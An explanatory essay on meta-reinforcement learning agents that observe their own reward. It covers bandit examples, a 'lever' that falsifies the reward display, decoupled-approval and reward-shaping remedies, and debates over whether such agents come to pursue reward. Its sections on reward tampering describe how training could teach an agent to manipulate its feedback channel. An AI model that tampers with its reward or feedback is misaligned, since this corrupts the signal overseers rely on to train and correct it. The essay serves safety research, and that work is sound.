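# Agents that observe their own reward, and whether they would manipulate the reward channel

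## Agents that receive their reward as an input

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. This score, called the reward, is a number that arrives after each action and reflects how well the action served the task the designers had in mind. Programs trained with RL play Go, steer stratospheric balloons and control walking robots. In most of them, training uses the reward to adjust the program, but the program never receives the reward as an input. Some designers do include the reward among the program's inputs, along with the camera image or the board position, and the finished program uses it to work out what the current task demands. Such a program might treat the reward purely as evidence about its task. It might also come to pursue the reward, which would give it a reason to interfere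 with whatever produces it. Researchers call this interference reward tampering or wireheading.

### Where reward enters in ordinary reinforcement learning

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The agent's behaviour is a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a function from states to probabilities of actions. In deep RL the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$, and training looks for weights that make the expected return high:

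$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode (one run through the task), and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

The algorithm that changes the weights is the optimiser. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the optimiser waits until an episode is over and then changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

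where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $\alpha$ a small step size. The gradient term gives the direction in weight space that makes the action $a_t$ more probable. The return sets how far the weights move that way, or, if it is negative, how far they move back. So the reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier on a change of weights. It is not among the arguments of $\pi$. The network computes its action from $s_t$ alone, and once training is over an engineer could disconnect the reward altogether without altering a single action.

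### Meta-reinforcement learning

A policy trained this way suits one task. If the designers change what earns reward, the network keeps doing what used to earn it until further training, which is slow, has changed the weights. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one network on many tasks, so that it learns how to adapt to a new task from its own experience of that task. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook. A robot trained in a single kitchen learns to find the pots in that kitchen, while one trained across many kitchens may learn to explore an unfamiliar kitchen, remember where things are, and soon cook competently there.

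This puts one kind of learning inside another. The outer loop is the training that changes the weights. It draws a task from a task distribution (a set of tasks with their probabilities), lets the network act in it, and adjusts the weights so that the network does better on average over tasks. The inner loop is the adaptation within one task. In some meta-RL methods, the inner loop still changes a few weights. In the methods relevant here, the weights stay fixed and the network's behaviour changes because the contents of its memory change. Language model researchers call this in-context learning.

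Meta-RL agents receive the reward as an input because the reward function is part of what varies between tasks, and they often can't identify it from anything else. For example, two kitchens may look identical, but one owner rewards the agent for making soup and the other for making salad. Beck and colleagues treat the task's identity as a hidden part of the environment's state, which the network has to infer from its observations. At each step, it observes the current state, its last action, and the last reward, $(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$. They note that outside meta-RL, the observations in problems with hidden states do not usually include the reward.

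Two groups arrived at this recipe for deep networks in 2016. At DeepMind, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from each step to the next. Its action at step $t$ depends on the whole history of the current episode,

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \{x_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, x_t\}$$

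where $x$ stands for the state. The network receives only the newest items at each step, and its internal state has to preserve whatever it needs from the older ones. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of rewards over all steps and episodes. Leaving out the discount factor, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$$

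with $\mathcal{D}$ the task distribution and $m$ the task drawn from it. Each episode brings a new task and an empty memory. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on tasks it had not met.

Reward now has two roles. The training reward is the number the optimiser uses to change the weights, and the outer loop maximises its sum. The observed reward is the number the network receives as an input, as part of the history from which the policy computes its next action. Wang and colleagues used the same number for both, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

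In parallel work at Berkeley and OpenAI, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network the state, its last action, its last reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. They let the network keep its memory across several episodes of one task and wiped the memory when a new task began. The title of their paper, *RL²*, is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow algorithm stores what it learns in the network's weights, and the fast one stores what it learns in the activations. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the research leading up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, still describes RL² this way. It adds that such a network doesn't have to be told to explore, because earning a high total reward over several episodes requires identifying the task early.

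### A bandit whose arms swap

A bandit problem shows how much the extra input changes. The agent chooses among several arms, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. Suppose there are two arms, where the left gives 1 and the right gives 0, and a network with no inputs outputs only a probability $p$ of choosing left. Training with REINFORCE pushes $p$ towards 1. If we then freeze the weights and swap the arms, the network keeps choosing left and getting no reward, because it has no input through which a failure could affect it. Resuming the training helps only slowly. After the swap the expected reward is $1-p$, and the expected change in the logit (the number from which the network computes $p$) is proportional to $p(1-p)$. That product is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, because the network then rarely tries the arm that now gives the reward.

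A recurrent network can be trained with its last action and last reward as inputs, on a two-armed bandit whose arms swap reward probabilities at unpredictable moments. After its weights are frozen, it still responds to a swap by trying the old arm a few more times, getting no reward, and changing to the other arm. The number of failures before it changes depends on how noisy the rewards are and how rare the swaps are. For example, if the good arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the bad arm with probability 0.25, the history so far might make the odds 99 to 1 that left is the good arm. A failure on the left is three times as likely if left is the bad arm, so each failure divides the odds by three, to 33, 11, 3.7, 1.2 and, after the fifth failure, 0.4 to 1. Ignoring the small chance of further swaps in the meantime, the policy that collects the most reward changes arm after five failures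 in a row. Training favours weights that produce behaviour close to this policy, although the optimiser never does the calculation.

The reward input leads to this switching only if the training tasks vary in a way that makes the reward informative. If the left arm had been the rewarded one in every training episode, always choosing left would have been optimal, and a recurrent network might well have learned to ignore its reward input. The switch is also weak evidence of what the network computes internally, because in this example the simple rule "after five zeros, switch" would produce nearly the same choices as a full Bayesian calculation.

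Wang and colleagues trained networks on closely related problems. In the simplest, each arm's reward probability was set at random and stayed fixed for the 100 choices of an episode. After 20,000 training episodes, and with its weights now fixed, the network lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for that problem. When they removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task. This is their most relevant result here, because it shows that the network's adaptation depends on the reward it observes.

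In another version, the better arm changed during the episode, often in some episodes and rarely in others, and only the sequence of rewards showed which kind of episode it was. The frozen network outperformed the two standard algorithms and a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. When Wang and colleagues fitted that rule to the network's choices, the best-fitting learning rate was higher in the episodes with frequent changes. The network had thus learned to adjust how quickly it adapts, which nobody had programmed it to do.

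A third version had eleven arms and only five choices per episode. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but its exact reward identified the good arm. The trained network chose the eleventh arm first and the good arm from then on. The first choice yields an expected reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random pick among the other ten, but over five choices this strategy averages 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms one by one. The network is using reward as information about the task, but a network pursuing a high total of observed reward would make exactly the same choices.

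The approach also works with richer inputs. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow repeatedly offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Practised monkeys guessed the first time and chose correctly from the second time on. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the test with pairs of photographs on a simulated screen, and their best networks did the same with photographs that had never appeared in training. Training was unreliable, however. With the better of two architectures and the best settings, 43% of runs reached top performance. Duan and colleagues put their network into small mazes with a hidden target. It needed 52 steps on average to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, although it occasionally lost track of where the target had been. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018), which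 discusses dopamine in the brain, concludes more generally that a reward signal can carry information about the structure of the task as well as adjust weights.

How much to read into such results is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues trained one network with a model-free algorithm, which reinforces actions without modelling the environment, and its choices in a two-stage decision task looked like those of a system that plans with a model. They warned against taking this at face value, because a model-free system can show the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspected that theirs did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more dismissive in the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. When part of the situation is hidden, basic theory already requires a good policy to depend on its history. In Shah's view, people see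 such a policy as a learning algorithm that has spontaneously emerged only because the literature on bandits uses the term "learning algorithms". This is a fair objection to the word "learning", but the observed reward still affects what the agent does next, and that is what matters for tampering.

### The exchange of 2019

The safety question came out of a discussion in September 2019, nearly three years after the first of these systems. The discussion began with an argument about agents that do not see their reward, in Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), which distinguished being optimised for something from optimising for it. Evolution optimised human beings for replication, but few people pursue replication as such. If they did, gamete donation would be far more popular. A bottle cap has also been heavily optimised, but it pursues nothing. By the same reasoning, a network that training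 has selected for high reward need not be pursuing reward. Mikulik imagines an agent that learns to reach the exits of mazes in which every exit door is red. It is then put in new mazes where the doors are blue and other objects are red. The agent might still find the exits, break down, or head competently for the red objects. In the last case, it would be natural to say that its goal had been red things all along.

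Mikulik then gave a reason to think that reward could not be the policy's objective. The policy chooses each action independently of the reward signal, which only alters the policy between actions, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This seems too strong as a general principle. People work for posthumous fame, which they will never have access to, and an agent with a good enough model of its own training could presumably aim at a reward it never sees. The principle is more plausible for simple agents, which cannot form a concept of their reward without direct access to it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) later opened a larger dispute over what trained agents optimise. Mikulik had also hedged the premise, writing that reward serves only to change the policy "standardly, at least", and meta-RL is an exception because the policy receives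 its reward as an input.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, addressed that gap in a reply, asking what happens if the agent does have access to its reward during training. Ngo compared this to humans having a small indicator in the corner of their visual field that lights up whenever they do something that increases the number or fitness of their descendants. Ngo expected such an indicator to help an agent better judge which courses of action are promising, although on hard tasks with sparse rewards the agent would still have to come up with the plans itself. Ngo also expected it to make tampering more likely. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so it was hard for evolution to make them desire it. If they had seen this indicator, they might have come to care about it, and later found out that it was controlled by a physical calculation they could interfere with.

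Another participant pointed out that in many systems the reward is known only at the end of an episode, too late to show it to the agent. The participant suggested joining several episodes into one long one, so that the agent could see rewards from earlier episodes during later ones. Duan and colleagues had in effect already built this, but their purpose was to make learning faster.

Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Mikulik on the ideas behind the essay, answered that a post with an experiment of this kind was nearly ready, and published it at once. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposed training an agent that observes its last reward, then altering that observation at test time. Hubinger was interested in whether a model carries its goal in its weights or has learned to look it up in its surroundings, as well as in tampering. An observed reward is about the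 simplest thing in an agent's surroundings that it could use to look up its goal.

The discussion under that post showed that "RL agent" has two meanings, which still causes confusion. It can mean a policy trained with RL, or an agent that maximises the expected reward it receives as an input, as the idealised mathematical agent AIXI does. An agent can fit the first meaning without fitting the second, so a commenter suggested calling them "RL-trained agent" and "reward-maximizer". The commenter added that an RL-trained agent without access to its rewards during training seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer. Hubinger always used "RL agent" in the first sense and thought that the second assumed what had yet to be shown. In the later discussion of *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a contributor said that whether a trained policy should be called an agent at all depends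 on whether it can do reinforcement learning in context, with its weights fixed. Meta-RL networks can, at least within the range of tasks they trained on, so they are agents by that standard. They are also RL-trained by construction, but whether they are reward-maximizers remains open.

### The question

Let $o_k$ be the observed reward at step $k$, and let $R_m(x_k, a_k)$ be what the current task $m$ pays for an action, whether or not the observed reward reports it correctly. Call the second quantity the latent task reward: the agent never receives the function $R_m$ itself and has to infer it. One agent might choose its actions so as to make

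$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} o_k \,\Big|\, \mathcal{H}_t\Big]$$

high. Another might do the same for

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} R_m(x_k, a_k) \,\Big|\, \mathcal{H}_t\Big]$$

and use the observed rewards in its history only to work out which task $m$ it faces. As long as the observed reward is accurate in training and no action there can corrupt it, the two sums are equal in expectation for every policy. Both agents then explore alike, change arms after the same five failures and earn the same return, and no score from training can tell them apart.

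The observed reward $o_k$ and $R_m$ diverge when an action can affect the reward channel (the software or hardware that computes the observed reward and delivers it to the agent) so that $o_k$ rises but $R_m$ does not. For an agent that adapts using its observed reward while its weights stay fixed, the question is whether it values that reward terminally, for its own sake, or uses it only as evidence about what the task rewards, and whether it would manipulate the channel if it could.

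## Tracing the reward number to the optimiser and to the agent

The training code specifies which reward number the optimiser uses and which the network receives, so reading it answers part of this question before anyone tests the agent. Wang and colleagues sent the same number to both, but Beck and colleagues describe several designs that separate the two. In some designs, the agent gets a few free episodes to explore each task. The network may observe its rewards in those episodes, but they do not count towards the training objective. A company might train a robot cook in laboratory kitchens with expensive sensors that detect scratched counters and water damage. Customers' kitchens lack these sensors, so the designers use the reward for training but leave it out of the network's inputs. Other designers train on frequent rewards, such as one for each step closer to a goal, but show the network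 only the rare reward for reaching the goal.

### The outer objective and the belief over tasks

With separate symbols for the training reward $r_t$ and the observed reward $o_t$, the outer loop's objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, m, \pi_\theta\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_t), \qquad \mathcal{H}_t = \{x_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, x_t\}$$

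The observed reward affects this sum only through the agent's actions. If a designer replaced every $o_t$ with random noise, the objective would still be the expected sum of $r_t$, but the network would score worse because it would have less information about its task.

To see what the observed reward contributes, suppose that the training reward is accurate, so that $r_t$ is what the current task really pays. Since the network has to infer its task $m$, the best it can do is to keep a belief, a probability $b_t(m)$ for each task given the history so far. The belief starts out equal to the task distribution, and Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

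$$b_{t+1}(m) \;\propto\; b_t(m)\; P_m(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)\; P_m(o_t \mid x_t, a_t)$$

The last factor is the probability of the observed reward if $m$ were the task. Tasks that made this reward likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The best policy then follows from treating the state and the belief together as one larger state, with the value

$$V_t(x, b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_m b(m)\, R_m(x, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x', b')\big] \Big\}$$

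where $x'$ and $b'$ are the next state and the next belief. Researchers call this construction a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and a policy that attains the maximum Bayes-optimal. The first term is the latent task reward that the agent expects under its current belief. The second is the value of everything that follows, including the use the agent will make of what it is about to learn. The observed reward enters only through the second term, because it turns $b$ into $b'$.

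*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. A nearby bush has food with probability 0.1, in which case each meal there is worth 150, and each trip between the plants has a reward of −5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the caterpillar's total reward is on average 420 if it stays on the weed, 280 if it moves to the bush for good, and 600 if it tries one meal at the bush and returns if there is no food. The trial meal is worth only 15 on average, less than a meal on the weed, but the caterpillar learns from it which plant to stay on.

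*VariBAD* (2019) points out that calculating such a policy exactly is intractable for all but the smallest tasks. It trains a network to approximate the belief and gives this approximation to the policy. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) builds on the formulation and stresses how heavily such policies depend on a task representation that they update continually. Networks like those of Wang and colleagues have no separate component for the belief, so any belief they keep must be in their memory.

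Trained networks do seem to keep something like a belief about their task. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in episodes of 20 steps. They chose tasks for which they could work out the optimal behaviour, and the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. They also compared what the two kinds of agent remember. In a bandit whose arms give a reward of 0 or 1, an optimal agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm, and a small additional network could translate between these records and the trained network's internal state with little error. This is weaker evidence than the match in behaviour, since the internal states of untrained networks often fitted about as well. Finding a belief inside a network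 would not reveal the network's goal, because an agent that wanted a high observed reward would need the same belief to predict which actions produce it.

### When the two numbers are always equal

Suppose that $o_t = r_t$ at every step of every episode that could occur in training. Then for all weights $\theta$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t o_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = J(\theta)$$

Both sums are the same function of the weights, so they have the same gradient and the same maximum. Each individual update is also the same, because the return $G_t$ by which REINFORCE multiplies the gradient is the same whichever number the optimiser adds up. Maximising one sum in training therefore maximises the other, so training cannot favour either as the network's goal.

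Wang and colleagues write that they train the weights to maximise "the sum of observed rewards", while Beck and colleagues refer to the return in tasks from the distribution. For an agent whose two numbers never differ, both descriptions are correct, and neither is evidence about what the network came to pursue. If the network pursues one number rather than the other, the cause must be something other than the reward, such as which goal is easier to represent.

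The two numbers can also be equal at every step while both measure performance on the task inaccurately.

### Ten pulls and a lever

In a small bandit problem, an agent has ten pulls and two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one. After each pull, a display shows the agent the payment.

A simple strategy is to pull one arm, switch if it pays 0, and then stay with the same arm to the end. The first pull earns 0.5 on average. If it pays 1, the probability that this arm is the good one rises from 0.5 to

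$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If it pays 0, the other arm is the good one with probability 0.9. Either way, the agent makes the remaining nine pulls on an arm that is good with probability 0.9, and each earns $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ on average. The total is

$$0.5 + 9 \times 0.82 = 7.88$$

An agent that never saw the display could only guess and would earn 5, while one that knew the good arm from the start would earn 9. Observing a single reward therefore adds 2.88. The strategy is not quite optimal, because it ignores the display after the first pull. An agent that keeps updating its belief and always pulls the arm that most of the results so far favour earns about 8.38, the most any strategy can earn on average.

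Now add a lever as a third action. Pulling it uses up one of the ten pulls, makes the display read 1, and earns nothing. An agent that pulls it ten times sees a total of 10 but earns 0. What the agent learns about the lever depends on whether the lever is there during training and on which number the optimiser reads.

| Case | Lever in training | What the optimiser reads | Training return for ten lever pulls | What training teaches |
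|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Absent | The display, which is always accurate | None, as it never happens | Nothing about the lever |
| B | Present | The altered display | 10 | To pull the lever |
| C | Present | A clean copy of the payment | 0 | To avoid the lever |

In **Case A**, the lever appears only after training. Two networks that treat the arms alike have the same training return, even if one would pull the lever at every opportunity and the other never would. The agent's belief doesn't predict what it will do either, because no task in the distribution contains a lever, and Bayes' rule gives no posterior for an observation that has probability zero under every task. Researchers can only find out what a trained network does when it first meets a lever by offering it one. Case A is the usual situation in simulated environments. *REALab* (2020), which introduces a simulator for studying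 tampering, points out that standard environments are built on the assumption that an agent's actions can never corrupt the feedback.

**Case B.** The lever is present in training, and the optimiser reads the same display as the agent. Pulling the lever ten times always earns a training return of 10, which is more than an agent could expect from the arms even if it knew which one was good. If the network starts out choosing the three actions equally often, each arm earns 0.5 per pull on average and the lever earns 1, for a mean of 0.67. Because the lever earns more than the mean and both arms earn less, training shifts probability to the lever from the first updates, until the network pulls little else.

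The display and the training reward are equal at every step here, so training still doesn't favour one over the other as a goal, but it does favour both over the latent task reward. It would do so even if the network had no reward input, because to the optimiser the lever is just a third arm that always gives reward. An agent that learned to pull the lever this way may be pursuing a high reading on the display, or it may only have learned to pull that lever, so the behaviour alone is poor evidence about how the agent values its observed reward.

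*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem more generally. A standard RL algorithm treats whatever feedback it receives as the reward, so it reinforces actions that inflate the feedback. In the paper's remedy, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, then carries out one while a supervisor rates the other. Suppose the supervisor rates the good arm 1 and the lever 0, and pulling the lever adds 2 to the rating the agent receives. In standard training, pulling the lever brings a rating of 2 and pulling the good arm brings 1, so training favours the lever. With separate draws, the good arm gets a rating of 3 if the agent is pulling the lever and 1 if it is not, while the lever gets 2 or 0, so the good arm is ahead by 1 either way.

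Uesato and colleagues proved that corruption then leaves the expected update unchanged. The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every rating, and that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to rate an action by its long-term consequences. They acknowledge that the first condition excludes many realistic kinds of tampering. In their experiments in REALab, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the agents with separate draws avoided tampering and still did well at the task.

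**Case C.** The lever is present in training, but the optimiser reads a clean copy of the payment that the lever cannot affect. A lever pull earns 0 and leaves the agent's belief unchanged, since the display reads 1 whichever arm is the good one. With the simple strategy, each lever pull gives up the 0.82 that an arm would have earned. A network that aimed for a high reading would pull the lever ten times and get a training return of 0, and the optimiser would change its weights accordingly. The same applies to a network that merely repeats any action after which the display read 1.

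Training penalises the pursuit of the display only in Case C, where the optimiser reads the clean copy, and even then only for one action. The network may have learned that displays can be wrong, or only that this particular action is useless, and training would look the same. Experiments are needed to find out which of these a network learns when its display is sometimes corrupted.

Even when a lever is present, it also has no effect on training unless the network tries it. At ten pulls per episode, the 20,000 episodes that Wang and colleagues used would give 200,000 pulls, so a network that chose the lever once in a million pulls would most likely never try it. Such a system would still be classed as Case B or C, but it would train as if the lever were absent. This matters more for realistic tampering, which might take a long sequence of unusual actions that random exploration would hardly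 ever produce.

### What to inspect in a real training system

In code, the reward number comes from a source such as a simulator's reward function, a sensor or a person's rating, and then goes to both the optimiser and the network's input. The inspector should list the actions that could alter the number and find out whether each takes effect before or after this split. If an action alters the number before the split, the optimiser and the network both receive the altered value, and training teaches the agent to take that action, as in Case B. If it alters only the copy sent to the network, the optimiser still receives the accurate value and training teaches the agent to avoid the action, as in Case C.

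An action could also alter only the optimiser's branch. For example, a lever might add 1 to the training log and leave the display at 0. Training would teach the network to pull the lever ten times, even though the display would show 0 each time. The agent would tamper with its training reward without gaining any observed reward, which again shows that a learned habit of tampering need not come from valuing the observed signal.

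Several details can mislead an inspector. Training code often rescales or clips rewards and adds bonuses. If it does so after the fork, the agent and the optimiser receive different numbers even when no one intended it. In systems like *VariBAD*, the network also learns to predict the reward, so a corrupted reward distorts what the network learns about its tasks. The inspector can check the logs to see whether any training episode contained the tampering action. The inspector also needs to know whether training continues after the agent is deployed. If it does, and the optimiser receives the number that the agent can now alter, a system that started in Case A has moved to Case B.

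Never Give Up, an agent for Atari games that are hard to explore, is a good system to practise on. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combine two rewards. The extrinsic reward $r^e_t$ comes from the game. The intrinsic reward $r^i_t$ is a bonus for reaching situations unlike those the agent has already visited. The training reward is

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

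and a single network learns policies for several values of $\beta$ at once, including $\beta = 0$. The network receives $\beta$ and both rewards from the previous step as separate inputs. The designers included the intrinsic reward because the training reward would otherwise vary in ways that the network could not predict from the game's state. So the network observes two numbers, and the optimiser uses a weighted sum of them. For the policy with $\beta = 0$, the intrinsic reward is still an input but earns nothing. The same observed number therefore contributes to the training reward under one setting and not under another, in one set of weights.

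Source code alone does not always show which reward trained an agent. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hybrid method in which the critic (the part of the system that estimates future reward) learns from a weighted combination of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. The method reduces to standard meta-RL when two of its coefficients are set to 1, so an inspector would also need the settings of the particular run.

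### Extra training reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

The training reward can differ from the reward the agent observes without changing what training favours. Designers often add bonuses to the training reward to speed up learning, and Lidayan and colleagues worked out which bonuses are harmless in meta-RL. In their setting, the optimiser receives the task's reward plus a bonus $F$, while the network observes only the task's reward, so the two rewards may differ at every step.

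The harmless bonuses have the form

$$F(h_{t+1}) = \gamma\, \phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and the potential $\phi$ is any function that assigns a number to a history. The bonus pays the agent for moving to a history with a higher potential and charges it for moving to a lower one. Added up over an episode with discounting, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first:

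$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\, \phi(h_{t+1}) - \phi(h_t)\big) = -\phi(h_0)$$

The history $h_0$ comes before the agent's first action, so no policy can affect it. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant, which leaves the best policy and the gaps between policies unchanged. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such bonuses preserve the best policy in ordinary RL, where the potential depends only on the current state. The extension to histories lets the potential also reflect what the agent has learned. Lidayan and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form changes the best policy in at least one problem.

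They tested the result on the bandit from the lever example, with ten pulls and arms that give a reward with probability 0.9 and 0.1. Without a bonus, the networks switched arms too much early in training and only gradually learned to settle on one. They therefore chose as the potential the number of times the agent has pulled the first arm that gave a reward. Ignoring discounting, the resulting bonus is 1 for each further pull of that arm. They set the potential to zero after the last pull, which subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end. With this bonus, the networks reached good performance sooner and still converged to the optimal strategy.

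The researchers then used the same count as a bonus, without the subtraction. If the first pull gives a reward and the agent never changes arm, the bonus is 1 after the first pull, 2 after the second and so on, which adds up to 55 before discounting. The arms' own rewards add up to at most 10. In one episode out of twenty, an agent that starts on a random arm will pull the bad arm first and get a reward from it anyway. The training return is then highest if the agent stays on the bad arm to the end, whatever it observes there. Networks trained with this bonus learned to stick to the first arm that gave a reward and never reached optimal performance.

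An inspector who finds a bonus in the optimiser's branch can check whether it has the potential-based form. Such a bonus cannot have changed which policy is best, although it may have changed how quickly training reached that policy or which policy an unfinished run produced. By the same theorem, a potential-based bonus cannot repair Case B, where the optimiser reads the altered display, because pulling the lever ten times would still be the best policy. A flat penalty of 1 for each lever pull would remove the incentive, but the designers would need to know about the lever and be able to detect its use.

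## What such an agent could have learned to pursue

If the observed reward and the training reward agree throughout training, we can't tell from the training code what the network has learned to pursue. Four hypotheses cover most of the possibilities. Each is compatible with a high score in some kind of training, so we can tell them apart only by what they predict after conditions change.

### Four hypotheses

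A signal-pursuing agent chooses actions that make the expected sum of its observed rewards high. Its choices depend on what the display will read, so a 1 from a lever counts as much as a 1 from a payment.

A task-inferring agent chooses actions with a high expected sum of latent task rewards. It uses reward readings only as evidence about which task it faces, so it stops using a reading if it learns that the reading is false.

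A fixed-goal agent chooses actions that make

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} g_\theta(x_k, a_k) \,\Big|\, \mathcal{H}_t\Big]$$

high, where $g_\theta$ is a function that the weights determine and the observed reward does not alter. Mikulik's imagined maze agent, which heads for red objects wherever it is, would be an example.

A rule-following agent has learned responses to histories, such as "after five zeros, switch", and nothing in its network both represents how good an outcome would be and steers the choice of action. The second condition is the defining one, because every policy is a function of the history.

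The ten-pull bandit shows how the predictions differ. Suppose the agent was trained as in Case A, with no lever and an accurate display, and then knows in advance about one of three changes. In the third, pulling a lever gives a reading of 0 and locks the display at 1 for the other nine pulls. This guarantees a total reading of 9, while the arms give at most 8.38 on average. The fixed-goal agent here has a built-in preference for one arm.

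| Agent | The arms swap payments and the display stays accurate | The display shows 0 for a payment and 1 for none | A lever locks the display at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-pursuing | Changes arm | Prefers the arm that pays less | Pulls it at the start |
| Task-inferring | Changes arm | Prefers the arm that pays more | Leaves it alone |
| Fixed-goal | Keeps to its arm | Keeps to its arm | Leaves it alone |
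| Rule-following | Changes arm | Prefers the arm that pays less | Pulls it only by chance |

The inverted display separates task-inferring agents from signal-pursuing ones, but not signal-pursuing agents from rule-following ones, because a rule of repeating whatever came before a 1 also leads to the arm that yields less. The locking lever separates those two, because using it means accepting a 0 now for the sake of later readings, which the agent has never had to do with a lever before.

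These predictions depend heavily on the agent knowing what has changed. A task-inferring agent that has never had reason to doubt its display would take a 1 after a lever pull as evidence that pulling the lever earns reward, and would pull it again. So if an agent finds the simple lever from Case A by chance and keeps pulling it, that behaviour fits every hypothesis except the fixed goal. Small bandit networks have no input through which anyone could tell them the display is wrong, so their behaviour is hard to interpret.

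Some agents can't be pursuing a fixed goal. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, their networks fell to chance on every bandit task, so they can't have relied on a stored preference for particular arms. That leaves three of the four hypotheses for these networks. A network could also fit several of the hypotheses at once, for example by pursuing a fixed goal in familiar rooms and following the observed reward elsewhere.

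### Goals in the weights and goals that point to an input

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss a similar distinction for mesa-optimisers, which are trained networks that themselves search for options that score well on some objective. They described two ways the network's objective could come to match the one used in training. Training might write the objective into the weights. Or the network might learn about the objective from its inputs, in which case the weights need only contain a pointer to what it has learned. They thought a pointer might be the easier solution when the inputs carry a lot of information about the objective, because the network then has reason to model that information anyway.

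A fixed-goal agent has its goal in the weights. Signal-pursuing and task-inferring agents both have pointers, but the first kind points to the signal itself and the second to the task that the signal gives evidence about. Similarly, one nurse might want the thermometer to read 37 degrees, while another wants the patient to be well. Both check the thermometer equally often and give the same medicine, but only the first would be satisfied by holding the thermometer under a warm tap. Showing that an agent gets its goal from an input therefore does not show which kind of pointer it has. A rule-following agent need not have an objective at all, so it may fall outside the paper's scheme.

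### Whether reward becomes the goal

The best-known argument against expecting agents to pursue reward is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Turner thinks RL will probably not produce agents motivated mainly by reward, because training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, these include recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already among those computations.

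Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward. Like Mikulik, Turner uses the example of evolution, and points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red objects if the goal is always red. Turner asks why an early agent would think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room where it works.

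Turner adds that a capable agent that cares about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave its reward button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead the agent to clear less rubbish later. Turner also argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the reward-maximising policy don't show that an agent would pursue reward, because they assume that the agent tries everything, which no real agent does.

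The comparison with blue walls applies poorly to an agent that observes its reward. Bandit networks can't do better than chance without their reward input, so the computations that training strengthens must include some that involve the observed reward, although these might use the reward only as evidence.

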